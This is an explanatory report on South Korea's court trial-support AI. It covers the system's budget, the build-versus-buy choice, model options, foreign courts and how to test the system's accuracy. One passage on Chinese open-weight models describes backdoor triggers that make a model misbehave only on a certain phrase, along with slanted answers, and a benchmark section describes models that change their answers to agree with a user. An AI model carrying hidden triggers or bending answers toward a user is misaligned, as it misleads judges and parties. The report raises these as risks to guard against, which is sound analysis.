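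The sources differ on how much the system is meant to help write judgments. KT's announcements describe help with drafting them. The Korea Times mentions only checks on draft rulings, and the Supreme Court official whom Choi quoted mentioned only case summaries and analysis of key issues. Drafting help would give the judge text to accept or change, whereas checks would comment on text the judge has already written. No source specifies how much of a judgment the finished system would write.

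Some of the more modest functions might do more to reduce delay. A civil case can't proceed until the court has delivered the complaint to the defendant, so software that finds a current address somewhere in the record could save weeks in some cases. Speech-to-text would spare staff a lot of typing. 최 reported that the project plan includes processing more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts. That is far too little to build a speech recogniser from scratch, so the developers are presumably adapting an existing one to legal vocabulary and courtroom noise.

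The settlement function would run before the first hearing in civil and family cases. It would estimate whether the parties are likely to settle, look up similar cases and show the amounts courts awarded in them. The plan marked it as optional, and KT left it out of its March 2026 list of the platform's services.

### Why the budget went unspent

On 12 October 2026 the lawmaker Kim Dong-ah released figures from the National Court Administration and the Sentencing Commission, which runs a separate AI project. 최's headline was that the courts had budgeted 10.8 billion won for AI in 2026 and spent nothing. The figures behind it, in billions of won, are these:

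| Project and budget year | Allocated | Spent in that year | Carried into the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-support AI, 2025 | 4.706 | 0.577 | 3.895 |
| Trial-support AI, 2026 | 4.239 | 0 by September | Not yet known |
| Sentencing-support AI, 2026 | 6.578 | 0 by September | Not yet known |

The National Court Administration spent 3.895 billion won on the trial-support system in the first half of 2026, but the system's figure is zero because that money was left over from 2025 and counts towards the 2025 budget. Altogether it had spent 4.472 billion won by the middle of 2026, or about 31% of the contract's value if all of it went to the consortium. Another 234 million won from 2025 appears in neither column and presumably lapsed.

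Such figures can arise even when nothing has gone wrong, because of how the state buys large IT systems. The budget runs from January to December, and an agency needs the money in its budget before it can sign a contract for the year's work. It pays most of the price after the contractor delivers the work and it passes inspection. If that happens after December, the agency can carry over money it has already committed under a contract.

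The first year fits this well. The consortium started in July 2025 and the pilot opened in February 2026, so most of the bill fell due in 2026. The second-year contract dates from April 2026. If the work takes about twelve months, the main payment will fall due in spring 2027, so an untouched budget in September 2026 is roughly what one would expect.

In 2025 the National Court Administration paid out 12.3% of the allocation, perhaps as an advance, which contractors on public projects can request. But in 2026 it had paid nothing by September, five months after signing. The consortium may not have asked for an advance, or the second phase may have started slowly. The spending figures don't show which. A list of which of the 128 requirements the consortium has met would be much more informative, but neither KT nor the court has published one.

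Kim Dong-ah called it a typical waste of the budget to leave money unspent and then ask for billions more. This is a weak criticism of the trial-support system, because the unspent money has not been lost and the courts can't sign a third-year contract in 2027 without a 2027 allocation. It would be fairer to ask whether the project is on schedule.

The allocations for 2025 and 2026 add up to 8.945 billion won. If all of that goes to the consortium, about 5.6 billion won remains for the last two phases, when most of the advanced functions are due. That may still be enough, because preparing millions of documents is a large early cost.

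Kim Dong-ah's office also complained that the National Court Administration had not done a separate privacy assessment for the project. The lawmaker promised to press the courts on both the spending and privacy at that month's parliamentary audit, the National Assembly's yearly questioning of public bodies. 최's article appeared before the audit and includes no reply from the National Court Administration, and no later published answer on the spending has surfaced.

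### The sentencing-support AI

About 61% of the 10.8 billion won in the headline, or 6.578 billion won, was for the sentencing-support AI, which is separate from the trial-support system. It belongs to the Sentencing Commission, a body under the Supreme Court that writes the guidelines judges consult when sentencing. The project's first budget, in 2026, was larger than the trial-support system's that year.

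The zero is more worrying here because the commission had planned to choose a contractor but had not by October, so nobody was under contract to build anything. A late payment date can't explain that. This makes Kim Dong-ah's criticism much stronger, although 최 does not report why the selection fell behind.

The courts have requested a combined 6.796 billion won for the two projects in 2027. 최 does not say how much of that is for the third year of KT's contract and how much is for the sentencing project, which has not yet begun.

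## Why did the courts build their own system instead of using a commercial one?

The courts' main stated reason is secrecy. Lee Nam-seok, an official in the National Court Administration's informatisation office, told judges at its first AI lecture in 2024 that internal data must not leak to outside companies such as OpenAI or Microsoft. The Asia Business Daily reported that the administration therefore preferred to run its AI on the courts' own servers. Building its own system also lets a judiciary avoid depending on a foreign company or another branch of the state, and fit a model to the work judges do.

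Each argument has some merit, but none is a reason to use a weak model. A court can now run strong models on its own servers, although they need far more hardware than the model KT built.

### What "in-house" means

The KT consortium builds the trial-support AI system, so it is in-house only in the sense that it runs on the court network. The questions judges type should stay on the court's machines. During development, however, the contractors have to handle court documents, because the job 최 described includes preparing those documents for the AI.

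The courts still have to trust private firms with their data, but they chose a consortium that works for them under a long contract instead of a service that runs on somebody else's computers. A commercial provider would also sign a contract, and providers of business chatbots usually promise not to train on the customer's text. But the provider's staff or a hacker could still access text stored on its computers, and a foreign court could order the provider to hand it over.

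### How strong is the secrecy argument?

A judge's question can reveal a lot even with no document attached. If a judge hearing a dispute over a merger of two listed companies asks when a court may declare a merger void, anyone who sees the question and knows which judge typed it could make a good guess about the case before investors do.

The argument gets much stronger once the system reads complaints, medical reports and briefs, which it doesn't do in the first phase. For a tool that only answers questions about the law, a court could reduce the risk more cheaply by removing names before sending a question to an outside chatbot. Switzerland has such a tool, Chat-TF, which replaces the names in a query, sends the query to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and puts the names back into the answer. The tool appears in the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026),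 a survey by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body. Removing names would not do much for the merger case, though, because the facts alone would identify the companies.

Keeping data on the court network helps only if the network is secure. 정 (2026) reported in *법원 해킹 시도 올해만 24만건…보안예산 10억원 '늑장 발주'로 날렸다* that there were about 240,000 attempts to hack it from January to the start of October 2026. North Korean hackers had caused a large leak of court data some years earlier. Even so, the National Court Administration ordered new security equipment so late that it lost the entire 1 billion won (about US$660,000) budgeted for it. A week later, a News1 headline described the Supreme Court's security work as "not yet" in place.

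An internal system keeps court data away from a commercial provider, but it makes the courts solely responsible for protecting that data, and a large provider probably has more security engineers than the South Korean judiciary does. Secrecy is still a good reason for an internal system, particularly for the later phases, and a better one if the courts also spend their security budget.

### Does owning the system make the courts independent?

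A foreign provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves, and its government can restrict exports. Kang Min-koo, a former presiding judge at the Seoul High Court and an early promoter of court computing, is worried about export restrictions. In an interview for 정 (2026), *강민구 변호사 'AI, 그 길을 묻다' 출간*, Kang argued that the United States now treats the most advanced AI as a strategic asset comparable to nuclear weapons. Kang concluded that supply could stop at any time and that South Korea therefore needs at least some minimal AI capability of its own. Kang is now a lawyer in private practice and does not speak for the courts.

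Some European countries have reached a similar view. CEPEJ cites the Swiss language model Apertus and the Polish model Bielik as part of a shift towards models that do not depend on global commercial suppliers.

The courts also had a reason to stay independent of the government's shared AI platform, which supports the civil servants' legal assistant and which they could perhaps have asked to use. The government is the defendant in most administrative lawsuits, and prosecutors bring the criminal cases. A losing party would have an obvious complaint if the judge had researched the law on a tool that the other side ran.

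Having its own system protects the judiciary from a sudden cut-off, but it creates a new dependence on KT. The licence for the published versions of Mi:dm 2.0 would let the courts keep running them without KT. The specialised legal version and the search software may have different terms, and press reports on the contract do not cover who will own them. Even with full rights, the courts would need engineers who understand the system well enough to maintain it, and organisations that contract out the whole job often end up with no such engineers.

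### Is a specialised model worth having?

A system built for Korean judges can use lower-court judgments that a chatbot searching the web can't reach. That advantage comes from the collection of judgments and its search index, which the courts could use with almost any model. Specialised work is therefore a strong reason to own the index, but a weaker reason to own a specially trained model. Extra training on legal text can help a model with terminology and the format of judgments, but a newer general model may overtake it within months.

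Fitting an AI system to judges' needs took substantial work in Shenzhen, in southern China. The city's intermediate court seconded 11 judges to work full-time on its system, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). They acted much like product managers, making sure each function suited judges' daily work. The developers fine-tuned a leading Chinese language model on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to legal questions, and have kept changing the underlying model since. No report on the South Korean project mentions judges working full-time with KT's engineers.

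### Does secrecy require a weaker model?

The strongest models are closed, meaning they run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. A court that wants to keep everything inside its own network generally has to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If open-weight models were years behind closed ones, keeping case data secret would leave judges with a much worse system.

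Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap with an index that combines results from several tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
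|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on the index and was the best open-weight model in December. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Ergo led among American open-weight models with 323.

Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, which is about the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, at its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on a third index. None of the three indexes measures Korean legal research, but they agree well enough to rule out a large general gap.

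Most of these models arrived too late for the February pilot. But Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, both before the courts signed with KT. Each was less than five months behind when its weights were released, so even then the courts did not have to use a weak model to maintain secrecy.

Cost is a better explanation for choosing a small model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. That is about 260 times as many as the larger version of Mi:dm 2.0. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 1.5 terabytes and need at least 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Mi:dm 2.0 fits on one without compression. A court serving many judges at once would need several copies of either model.

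How much judges lose with a small model depends on the task. In the first phase, the model mainly has to summarise passages that the search has found, which a small model can often do well. If the search brings up the wrong cases, a stronger model won't necessarily fix the answer. A small model is most likely to fall short in the second phase, which will be harder because the software has to work out what the parties disagree about across hundreds of pages of briefs.

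### Chinese models and the alternatives

The best open-weight model is Chinese, and a South Korean court that used it would face questions about security, including whether data would go to China. A downloaded model is a large file of numbers, and it can't send anything to its developer from a network that blocks outside connections. The DeepSeek app, by contrast, sends what people type to the company's servers. In February 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had new downloads of the app suspended over how it handled users' data.

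Other risks remain even on a closed network. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears, and nobody has a reliable way to find such a trigger by inspecting the parameters. A model may also give slanted answers on subjects that are sensitive in China. The obvious test would be a case where a Korean chipmaker accuses a Chinese rival of stealing trade secrets. Showing the sources next to each answer would help the judge catch a distorted summary, but it wouldn't help the judge notice that the model left out a precedent.

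The courts have other options besides Kimi and a very small Korean model. Ergo is American and has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so a compressed copy would fit on one server with eight large graphics processors. Korean developers also released much larger models than Mi:dm 2.0 around the start of 2026. LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion and Upstage's Solar Open has about 100 billion. These Korean models would satisfy Kang's call for Korean capability and avoid most of the worry about Chinese models. Whether they are better at Korean legal research is unknown, but the courts could test this fairly cheaply by giving several models the same questions and the same retrieved passages.

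### The case for buying

An internal model falls further behind the best closed models the longer it goes without being replaced. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind within a month of its release, just because a month had passed. If the courts installed the best open-weight model once a year, they would start perhaps three months behind the best closed model and be about 15 months behind by the end of the year. They would also have to test each new model before giving it to judges. KT was already offering Mi:dm 2.0 in July 2025, and the contract runs until about April 2029.

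이데일리 reported the need for up-to-date law. This also favours a commercial service, because it has an open connection to the outside world. But the courts can manage this problem, since the Supreme Court itself issues the most important new rulings.

Commercial models are also cheap to use. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison. A question with 12,000 tokens of retrieved passages and a 500-token answer would cost about 3 cents, or more if the model reasoned at length first. At that rate, the 14.5 billion won contract would pay for more than 300 million questions.

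The comparison is partly unfair to the courts, because much of the contract pays for preparing millions of documents, building the search and adding functions such as speech to text. The courts would need most of this whichever model they used. Buying a commercial model could save them the cost of training, running and replacing their own, but none of the reports on the contract gives a figure for these costs or for upkeep after 2029. Lee acknowledged in 2024 that legal technology takes enormous budgets and manpower, and that the judiciary was still working out which functions it could manage.

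The courts have good reasons to own the collection and the search, and to keep any system that reads case records on their own servers. They have much weaker reasons to rely on one small model from the contractor, because they could replace it whenever a better downloadable model appeared and keep the same security and independence.

### What judges may do with ChatGPT and Gemini

Meanwhile, the courts have also helped judges use commercial AI. In March 2026 the National Court Administration began distributing the *AI Guidebook for Judges (Prompt Engineering)*, which explains how to use tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in trial work. The Asia Business Daily reported that a group of eight judges and one secretary had been preparing it since October 2025. The group's leader, Presiding Judge Kwon Changhwan, thought judges needed practical experience with commercial AI, and pointed out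 that courts have limited money and staff.

The guidebook starts with how AI works and where it fails, then gives judges a checklist. Among other things, judges should ask themselves:

- Have I used the output only as reference material and made the final decision myself?
- Have I checked it separately, on the assumption that it may contain errors?
- Have I clearly defined why I am using AI and how much personal data it will process?

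The guidebook suggests writing a prompt that gives the AI a role, a task and a goal, then explains the background and the format of the answer. The judge then asks follow-up questions and checks the result. More advanced techniques include showing the model a few sample summaries to imitate, or having it argue a case as the plaintiff's lawyer and then as the defendant's, with each side answering the other's most recent point.

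The book's 20 worked examples range from easy to difficult. An easy one is rewriting the gist of a judgment in more readable language. Intermediate ones include translating foreign legal literature, calculating how long a defendant has spent in detention, and checking whether the precedents in a party's brief exist. A difficult one is working out whether an international convention applies to a civil case.

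Some of these tasks involve only public material, but others come close to the information that Lee wanted to keep from OpenAI and Microsoft. In one example, a judge uses AI to check a medical expert's opinion for errors, such as a miscalculated loss of earning capacity. The judge can hardly do that without entering details of somebody's injuries. In another, a judge asks the AI to identify the issues in the plaintiff's claims and decide whether the facts satisfy each legal requirement. The checklist makes judges think about personal data, but each user must still make a difficult judgement, and removing the names may not be enough.

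The secrecy argument for an internal system is also weaker if judges don't want to use it. If the court's own system gives worse answers than ChatGPT, as some users of the pilot have complained, judges have a reason to use outside tools instead. CEPEJ calls unauthorised use of public commercial tools in the judiciary "shadow AI" and treats it as a security risk. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied Shenzhen's system, told 第一财经 that many judges already use ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek privately. Liu concluded that courts would do better to give them an internal model, which is safer and easier to control.

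### How other courts have chosen

The National Court Administration commissioned a study from Seoul National University that covered courts in the United States, Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chatbots, Verdict Prediction, Compensation Claims... Foreign Courts Expanding AI Usage*. The researchers recommended AI assistance for trials but wanted a more thorough review before the courts adopted any system for evaluating sentences. The study finished in November 2024, a month after officials had drawn up their plan for an AI platform, so it can't have been the only basis for the decision to build one.

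Los Angeles County and Shenzhen have taken very different approaches:

| | South Korea | Los Angeles County | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2026 | February 2026 | June 2024 |
| Who makes it | KT consortium | Learned Hand, a start-up | The court and an AI company |
| Who can use it | Judges and court staff | A select group of judges | Judges in the city's courts |
| Reads case files | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
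| Drafts text for judgments | Not yet | Offers drafting help | Yes, the reasoning |
| Published results | No accuracy or time figures | None at the announcement | Over 600,000 cases |

Los Angeles County bought its service from Learned Hand, which makes AI specifically for courts. The company's tools summarise cases, do research and help with drafting, as Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reported. Every output links to its source in the case file. South Korea opened a much more limited tool to judges and staff throughout its courts. Los Angeles gave its tool to only a few judges, so the court can watch closely for mistakes before many cases depend on the software. But the vendor's software has to process confidential case files from the start, which the South Korean courts wanted to avoid.

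Shenzhen's system is closer to the South Korean model, since it belongs to the court and a private company helped build it, but it goes further. It identifies the issues in dispute from the complaint, the answer and the evidence, and suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, it drafts the reasoning for the judge to revise. China's Supreme People's Court has added these functions to a national platform and is testing them in 23 courts.

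The figure of 600,000 cases measures how much the system was used, not whether it saved time or improved decisions. Liu interviewed about twenty judges and developers in 2024 and found that many judges resisted the system at first, but most came to use it often after trying it. Judges who handled small loan disputes saw little point in it because those cases need little reasoning. These interviews are better evidence of the system's usefulness than the case count, although twenty people are a small sample.

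Liu also considers the risk of hallucination in Shenzhen very low, partly because judges there do not cite earlier decisions in their reasoning. The software mostly has to retrieve statutes, which are easier to find and check. This reason does not apply in South Korea, where the system's main purpose is to find the right precedent.

Whether a judiciary builds or buys may depend a lot on how it is organised. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States. Brazil's courts build their own generative AI, helped by strong central leadership and a shared commitment to digital records. American courts are much less centralised, so they run more local pilots and have adopted fewer systems built specifically for courts. South Korea looks more like Brazil, with one administration, one network and decades of digital records.

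Public bodies also run most of the 176 court technology tools in CEPEJ's survey, with companies and universities in a supporting role. The survey covers 51 tools added in 2025, 33 of which support decisions in some way. It also lists commercial products such as Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, partly because some courts now officially provide them to staff. European courts, like South Korea's, therefore use both publicly run and commercial tools.

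The survey contains little evidence about which kind works better. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way to collect data on what these tools achieve, and that developers often pursue the technology for its own sake, without a clearly defined problem to solve. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but CEPEJ has so far found no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

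## How well does it work, and how would one know?

Nobody outside the courts can tell how accurate the trial-support AI system is, because the public evidence consists mainly of two critical comments in a newspaper. No figures from the National Court Administration on accuracy, use or user satisfaction have become public, so the closest measurements come from tests of other AI models on Korean law. Companies in the KT consortium took part in three of those tests.

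### What users have said

이데일리 published both comments on 23 November 2026, nine months into the pilot. One came from a judge surnamed Kim, who hears civil cases at the Seoul Central District Court and said that some associate judges in particular try to use the system. Kim added that its results quite often miss the point, so it is only good for reference. Associate judges are the two members of a three-judge panel other than the presiding judge. They usually write the first draft of a judgment, so they have the most to gain from faster research.

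The other speaker, who compared the system to a web portal's search engine, said its weakness stands out even more next to generative AI. The headline makes the stronger claim that judges are shunning the tool.

These are two people's opinions, and neither comment includes a count of questions tried or wrong answers. "Only good for reference" is a milder criticism than it sounds, because the Supreme Court itself left the final review to the user. Kim's complaint that irrelevant results are common is more serious.

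Complaints like this probably overrepresent the errors that are easy to notice. A judge notices at once when a question about a lease deposit brings up a fraud case, but may never notice that a full-bench ruling is missing. The court's plan to improve the system with user comments has the same limitation, since users can only report the errors they notice.

In a companion article, an interviewee told 이데일리 that accuracy matters most in legal AI because lawsuits decide people's property and liberty. According to the headline, legal AI needs up-to-date statutes and precedents and stronger automatic checking. KT's research already includes a simple check: when Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write practice questions from statutes, they discarded every question whose quoted legal text did not appear word for word in the statute. The courts could run the same check on the system's answers, which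 would catch invented quotations but not real ones that are irrelevant to the question.

### The figures the courts have not published

The courts may well have internal results. The Korea Times reported in February 2026 that the pilot was under evaluation and that the courts planned to make the first phase more accurate, but neither it nor Choi gave a starting accuracy or a target. The 2025 strategy plan lists many functions, but Asia Business Daily reported no required level of accuracy for them. The National Court Administration gave a lawmaker figures in October, but those that 최 reported cover only money and documents. The survey of judges that The Korea Herald covered in November was about false precedents cited in court cases, not errors in the court's own tool.

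Usage figures would be the easiest evidence to publish. A system on the court network presumably logs how many judges tried it, how many came back a month later, and how often they opened the precedents listed under an answer. A steep fall in use after the first month would support the claim that judges are avoiding it. High usage would be harder to interpret, because people keep using a mediocre tool when it is the only one they are allowed to use for confidential questions.

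### A test built around court work

The published test closest to the courts' plans is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 true-or-false items from researchers at Seoul National University and KT. They drew its four tasks partly from the courts' strategy plan. Two of them, summarising judgments and picking out relevant precedents, resemble what the pilot does now. The other two, identifying the legal issues and linking evidence to the parties' claims, are closer to the second phase.

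In each item, the model gets a legal text and a statement about it, and must decide whether the statement is true. For the precedent task, the text describes the facts of a dispute and lists candidate cases with a short extract from each. The statement names some of these cases as relevant. The researchers made false statements by planting a specific kind of error. For hallucination, they might add a realistic Supreme Court case number that isn't in the official database. For omission, they removed something the law requires. Three practising lawyers reviewed every item, and a former judge checked that the instructions were realistic.

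The team tested 13 models, including commercial, open and Korean ones. Many did worst at picking out precedents, and omission was the most common type of error. This is a concern for a tool whose main purpose is to find the right precedent.

Some of the items test whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked about the same judgment twice, first neutrally and then with a hint at the answer, such as a preference for the lower court's view when a later ruling went the other way. The model failed if its answer changed. Judges could easily give such hints by accident, for example by asking "Why is the buyer liable for the deposit?" instead of "Who is liable for the deposit?"

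The results apply only partly to the pilot. It's unknown whether the pilot uses any of the 13 models. The models also chose from a list of candidate cases, whereas a real system has to find the relevant few among a huge number of judgments. The wrong cases on the list were unrelated to the dispute, although the reviewers made sure they were not too easy to rule out. An overruled decision on exactly the right point, like Judgment B in the lease example, would be harder to rule out, though a label in the index could flag it.

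Individual scores are also imprecise. The precedent task has 50 omission items, and a model that guessed would get about half of them right. If a model got 80% right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the finding that many models share a weakness is more reliable than a ranking of two models with similar scores.

### KT's own legal model

KT, the contractor, has published test results for LegalMidm, the legal version of its Mi:dm 2.0 model. There is no public confirmation that the pilot uses LegalMidm, but the results are a good indication of what KT could do with a model of that size.

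Jang and colleagues set aside 100 examples of each task for testing and compared LegalMidm with four larger general models. GPT-4o marked the written answers three times, apparently out of 10, and the table gives the average marks.

| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice, correct | Open legal questions | Questions on a supplied document | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalMidm | 11 billion | 65% | 6.10 | 8.94 | 8.62 |
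| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 45% | 5.50 | 8.58 | 8.39 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 40% | 5.78 | 8.71 | 8.55 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 32 billion | 27% | 6.49 | 8.48 | 8.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 26% | 6.18 | 9.07 | 8.64 |

LegalMidm's lead in multiple choice is too large to be luck, even with 100 questions. On open legal questions, which are the most similar to what a judge types into the pilot, two of the general models scored higher. All four general models date from 2024, so beating them is weak evidence of how LegalMidm compares with what a court could install today.

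Every model scored much higher with a document than without one. The two tasks use different questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that even a small model can answer well from the right passage, which this test always supplied.

Jang and colleagues also report a second score for written answers, ROUGE-L, where LegalMidm has a much larger lead. For summaries it got 47.9 out of 100 and the next best model 32.4. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer matches a reference answer word for word and in the same order. If the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in order but possibly with gaps, has L words, and the two texts have m and n words, the score is:

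ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

This is a poor measure of legal accuracy. Suppose the reference is "The buyer must return the deposit if the tenant registered before the sale". A summary with "after" in place of "before" reverses the rule, but it matches 12 of the 13 words and scores 24/26, or 0.92. "A purchaser owes the money back provided registration came first" is correct, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference and scores 2/23, or 0.09.

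LegalMidm probably leads on ROUGE-L because it learned from examples written in the same style as the references. GPT-4o gave the models' summaries nearly equal scores, but it also wrote some of LegalMidm's training data and may favour answers that resemble its own. None of the reported scores came from a Korean judge.

### Finding cases among 1.2 million

LBox, another consortium member, has tested the search step. *LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) describes a test with 1.2 million Korean cases and queries about 411 types of crime. Earlier tests of this kind used between 100 and 55,000 cases. A larger collection makes the test harder because it contains many more cases that resemble the right one. Picking the right fraud judgment out of 100 mixed cases is easy, but a national collection may hold thousands of fraud judgments with similar facts.

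Kim and colleagues criticised both keyword matching and vector search for returning cases that look similar but are legally irrelevant, which is also what users of the pilot complain about. Their model first works out the legal elements of the query case, such as deception and financial loss in a fraud, and then writes text that leads to matching cases. At each step the software lets the model choose only words that continue a passage in the collection, so it can write only existing passages, each of which points to a real case.

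This method beat the others in the test by 6% to 20%. The pilot could eventually benefit from the method, but there is no report that it does. The test also covers only criminal cases and measures how well a method finds similar ones, whereas a judge in a civil dispute often needs the ruling that governs a point of law.

Other Korean researchers have built datasets for summarising judgments, predicting outcomes and answering the public's legal questions with citations to statutes. In July 2026, five months after the pilot opened, *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* reviewed this work and concluded that fully grounded and verifiable legal AI was still a challenge.

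### Studies of legal research tools

The best-known studies of false answers in legal AI are American, and *TriBench-Ko* summarises two of them. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues tested language models on questions about 15,000 US federal cases and found hallucination rates of 58% to 88%, depending on the level of the court and the prominence of the case. The models also often accepted a user's mistaken assumption about the law. In 2025 Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools designed for legal research and found that they still hallucinated, even though they search a legal database before answering.

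The 58% to 88% range comes from models from 2024 or earlier that answered from memory, so it provides almost no evidence about how a current model performs when given the right judgment. The second study is more relevant to South Korea because its tools work in broadly the same way as the pilot, but its error rates also come from products of that time. Later research suggests that the problem has changed but still exists. In 2026, the 13 models in *TriBench-Ko* still had trouble with precedents and omissions, though stronger models have come out since.

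A search step doesn't guarantee a correct answer in the Korean system either, but the rates can't be applied to it, because they depend on the language, the collection, the search and the model. The Korean courts have the advantage of their own collection of judgments and the drawback of a probably smaller model. Nobody can work out the pilot's accuracy from such factors, so the courts would have to test it directly.

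### Choosing the questions

A proper test would start with questions that judges have had to research, in rough proportion to the courts' work. It should include extra questions on points where the law has recently changed, because an outdated answer is especially dangerous there and a random sample might contain very few such questions.

Each test question should state the point of law. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a test of case search in Singapore law, criticises earlier tests for using facts, whole judgments or the text around a citation as the query without stating the legal principle for which the court cites the precedent. On such tests, a system could get credit for finding a case that involves the right kind of dispute but decides the wrong issue.

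If a test question comes from a decided case whose judgment is in the collection, the system only has to find that judgment and copy its citations. The testers would have to remove the judgment and any appeal decisions from the index, or take their questions from pending cases.

Two or three judges should agree on a list of the precedents that govern each question before anyone sees the system's answers. *TriBench-Ko* took the citations in the original judgment as the right answers. That is a sensible start, but a court may cite some cases only in passing, and the original judge may have missed a governing precedent.

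### Marking the answers

The first score should be the share of governing precedents that the system finds. If a test's 300 questions have 450 governing precedents in total and the system finds 405, the share is 90%. The testers should also record how many irrelevant cases the system returns, since it could find almost every precedent by returning a hundred cases per question.

The second score is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A link to a whole judgment isn't enough, because a judge who has to read 40 pages to find the supporting paragraph loses much of the time the system was meant to save. According to *UK-PRBENCH* (2026), which tests searches for individual paragraphs in British judgments, most research on case search scores whole documents.

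The search for statutes needs to be scored as well. *KoBLEX* (2025) shows one way to do this, using questions that require several legal provisions and a collection of about 233,500 provisions from 608 Korean statutes. It scores each search in two ways. An exact match requires all the right provisions and no others. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of retrieved provisions that are right with the share of right provisions that the search retrieved. If a question requires two provisions and the search returns both plus an irrelevant one, the shares are 2/3 and 1, so the F1 score is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while the exact match score is 0.

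The F1 score is the more useful of the two for a research tool, because one extra provision does little harm. But *KoBLEX* contains only statutes still in force, so the courts would have to add old versions for criminal cases.

Judges should mark the answers without knowing who or what produced them. The pilot's answers could be mixed with answers from another downloadable model given the same passages, and from a judicial researcher using the existing search site. The human answers are important because people miss precedents too. If researchers using the existing site found only 80% of the relevant precedents, a system that found 90% would be a big improvement despite its errors.

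Two judges should mark each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each judge passes 85% of the answers and they agree on 90% of them. Two judges who passed 85% at random would already agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

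A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judges' kappa of 0.61 means they agree reasonably well, but they should probably discuss what counts as a sound answer before marking the rest.

### What the numbers would mean

The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the pilot. Suppose the system finds the governing precedents for 90% of questions and summarises its sources faithfully in 95% of answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share of sound answers is:

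0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

About one answer in seven would then have a serious fault. The failures may not be independent, because a difficult question could cause both. The share of sound answers would be 90% if every unfaithful summary occurred in an answer that also missed a precedent, and 85% if the two failures never occurred together. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference at these error rates.

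A result from a sample also has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 300 questions and a result of 90%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points. The true share would plausibly be anywhere from 86.6% to 93.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 1,200.

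Three hundred questions would be enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but not to settle every comparison. If only 60 of them were on family law, a 90% score in family law would have a margin of error of 7.6 points. If two systems scored 90% and 85% on separate sets of 300 questions, the difference would be slightly too small to show which was better. Giving both systems the same questions usually helps, because neither can get an easier set.

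The marking is feasible. If two judges each spent 20 minutes on every answer, 300 answers would take them 200 hours in total, or about five working weeks for one judge. Writing the questions and agreeing on the precedents would take longer, but the courts could reuse them whenever KT changed the model or the search.

### Time saved after checking

Judges should also do some of the research themselves under timed conditions. Each judge could answer a randomly chosen half of the questions with the pilot and the other half with the old search site. Timing should continue until the judge has opened the sources and is satisfied with the answer, because almost any system would look fast if timing stopped when the summary appeared.

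Suppose ordinary research on a question takes 40 minutes, and asking the system and checking its answer takes 20. When the answer is unsound, the judge also has to do the ordinary research, which adds 40 minutes. With 85.5% of answers sound, the average is 20 + 0.145 × 40 = 25.8 minutes, which saves about 14 minutes per question.

Slower checking could erase the saving. If asking and checking took 35 minutes, the average would be 35 + 5.8 = 40.8 minutes, slightly longer than without the AI, even with equally accurate answers. The system saves time only if the share of sound answers is higher than the time spent asking and checking divided by the ordinary research time. Clear links to the right paragraph, which make checking faster, could therefore help judges as much as a better language model.

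This calculation assumes that the judge notices every unsound answer. A judge who misses an unsound answer stops after 20 minutes, and the test records a time saving for a wrong result. The testers therefore have to mark the judge's final answer as well as the system's. They should repeat the test after some months of use, in case judges check less carefully once they trust the system.

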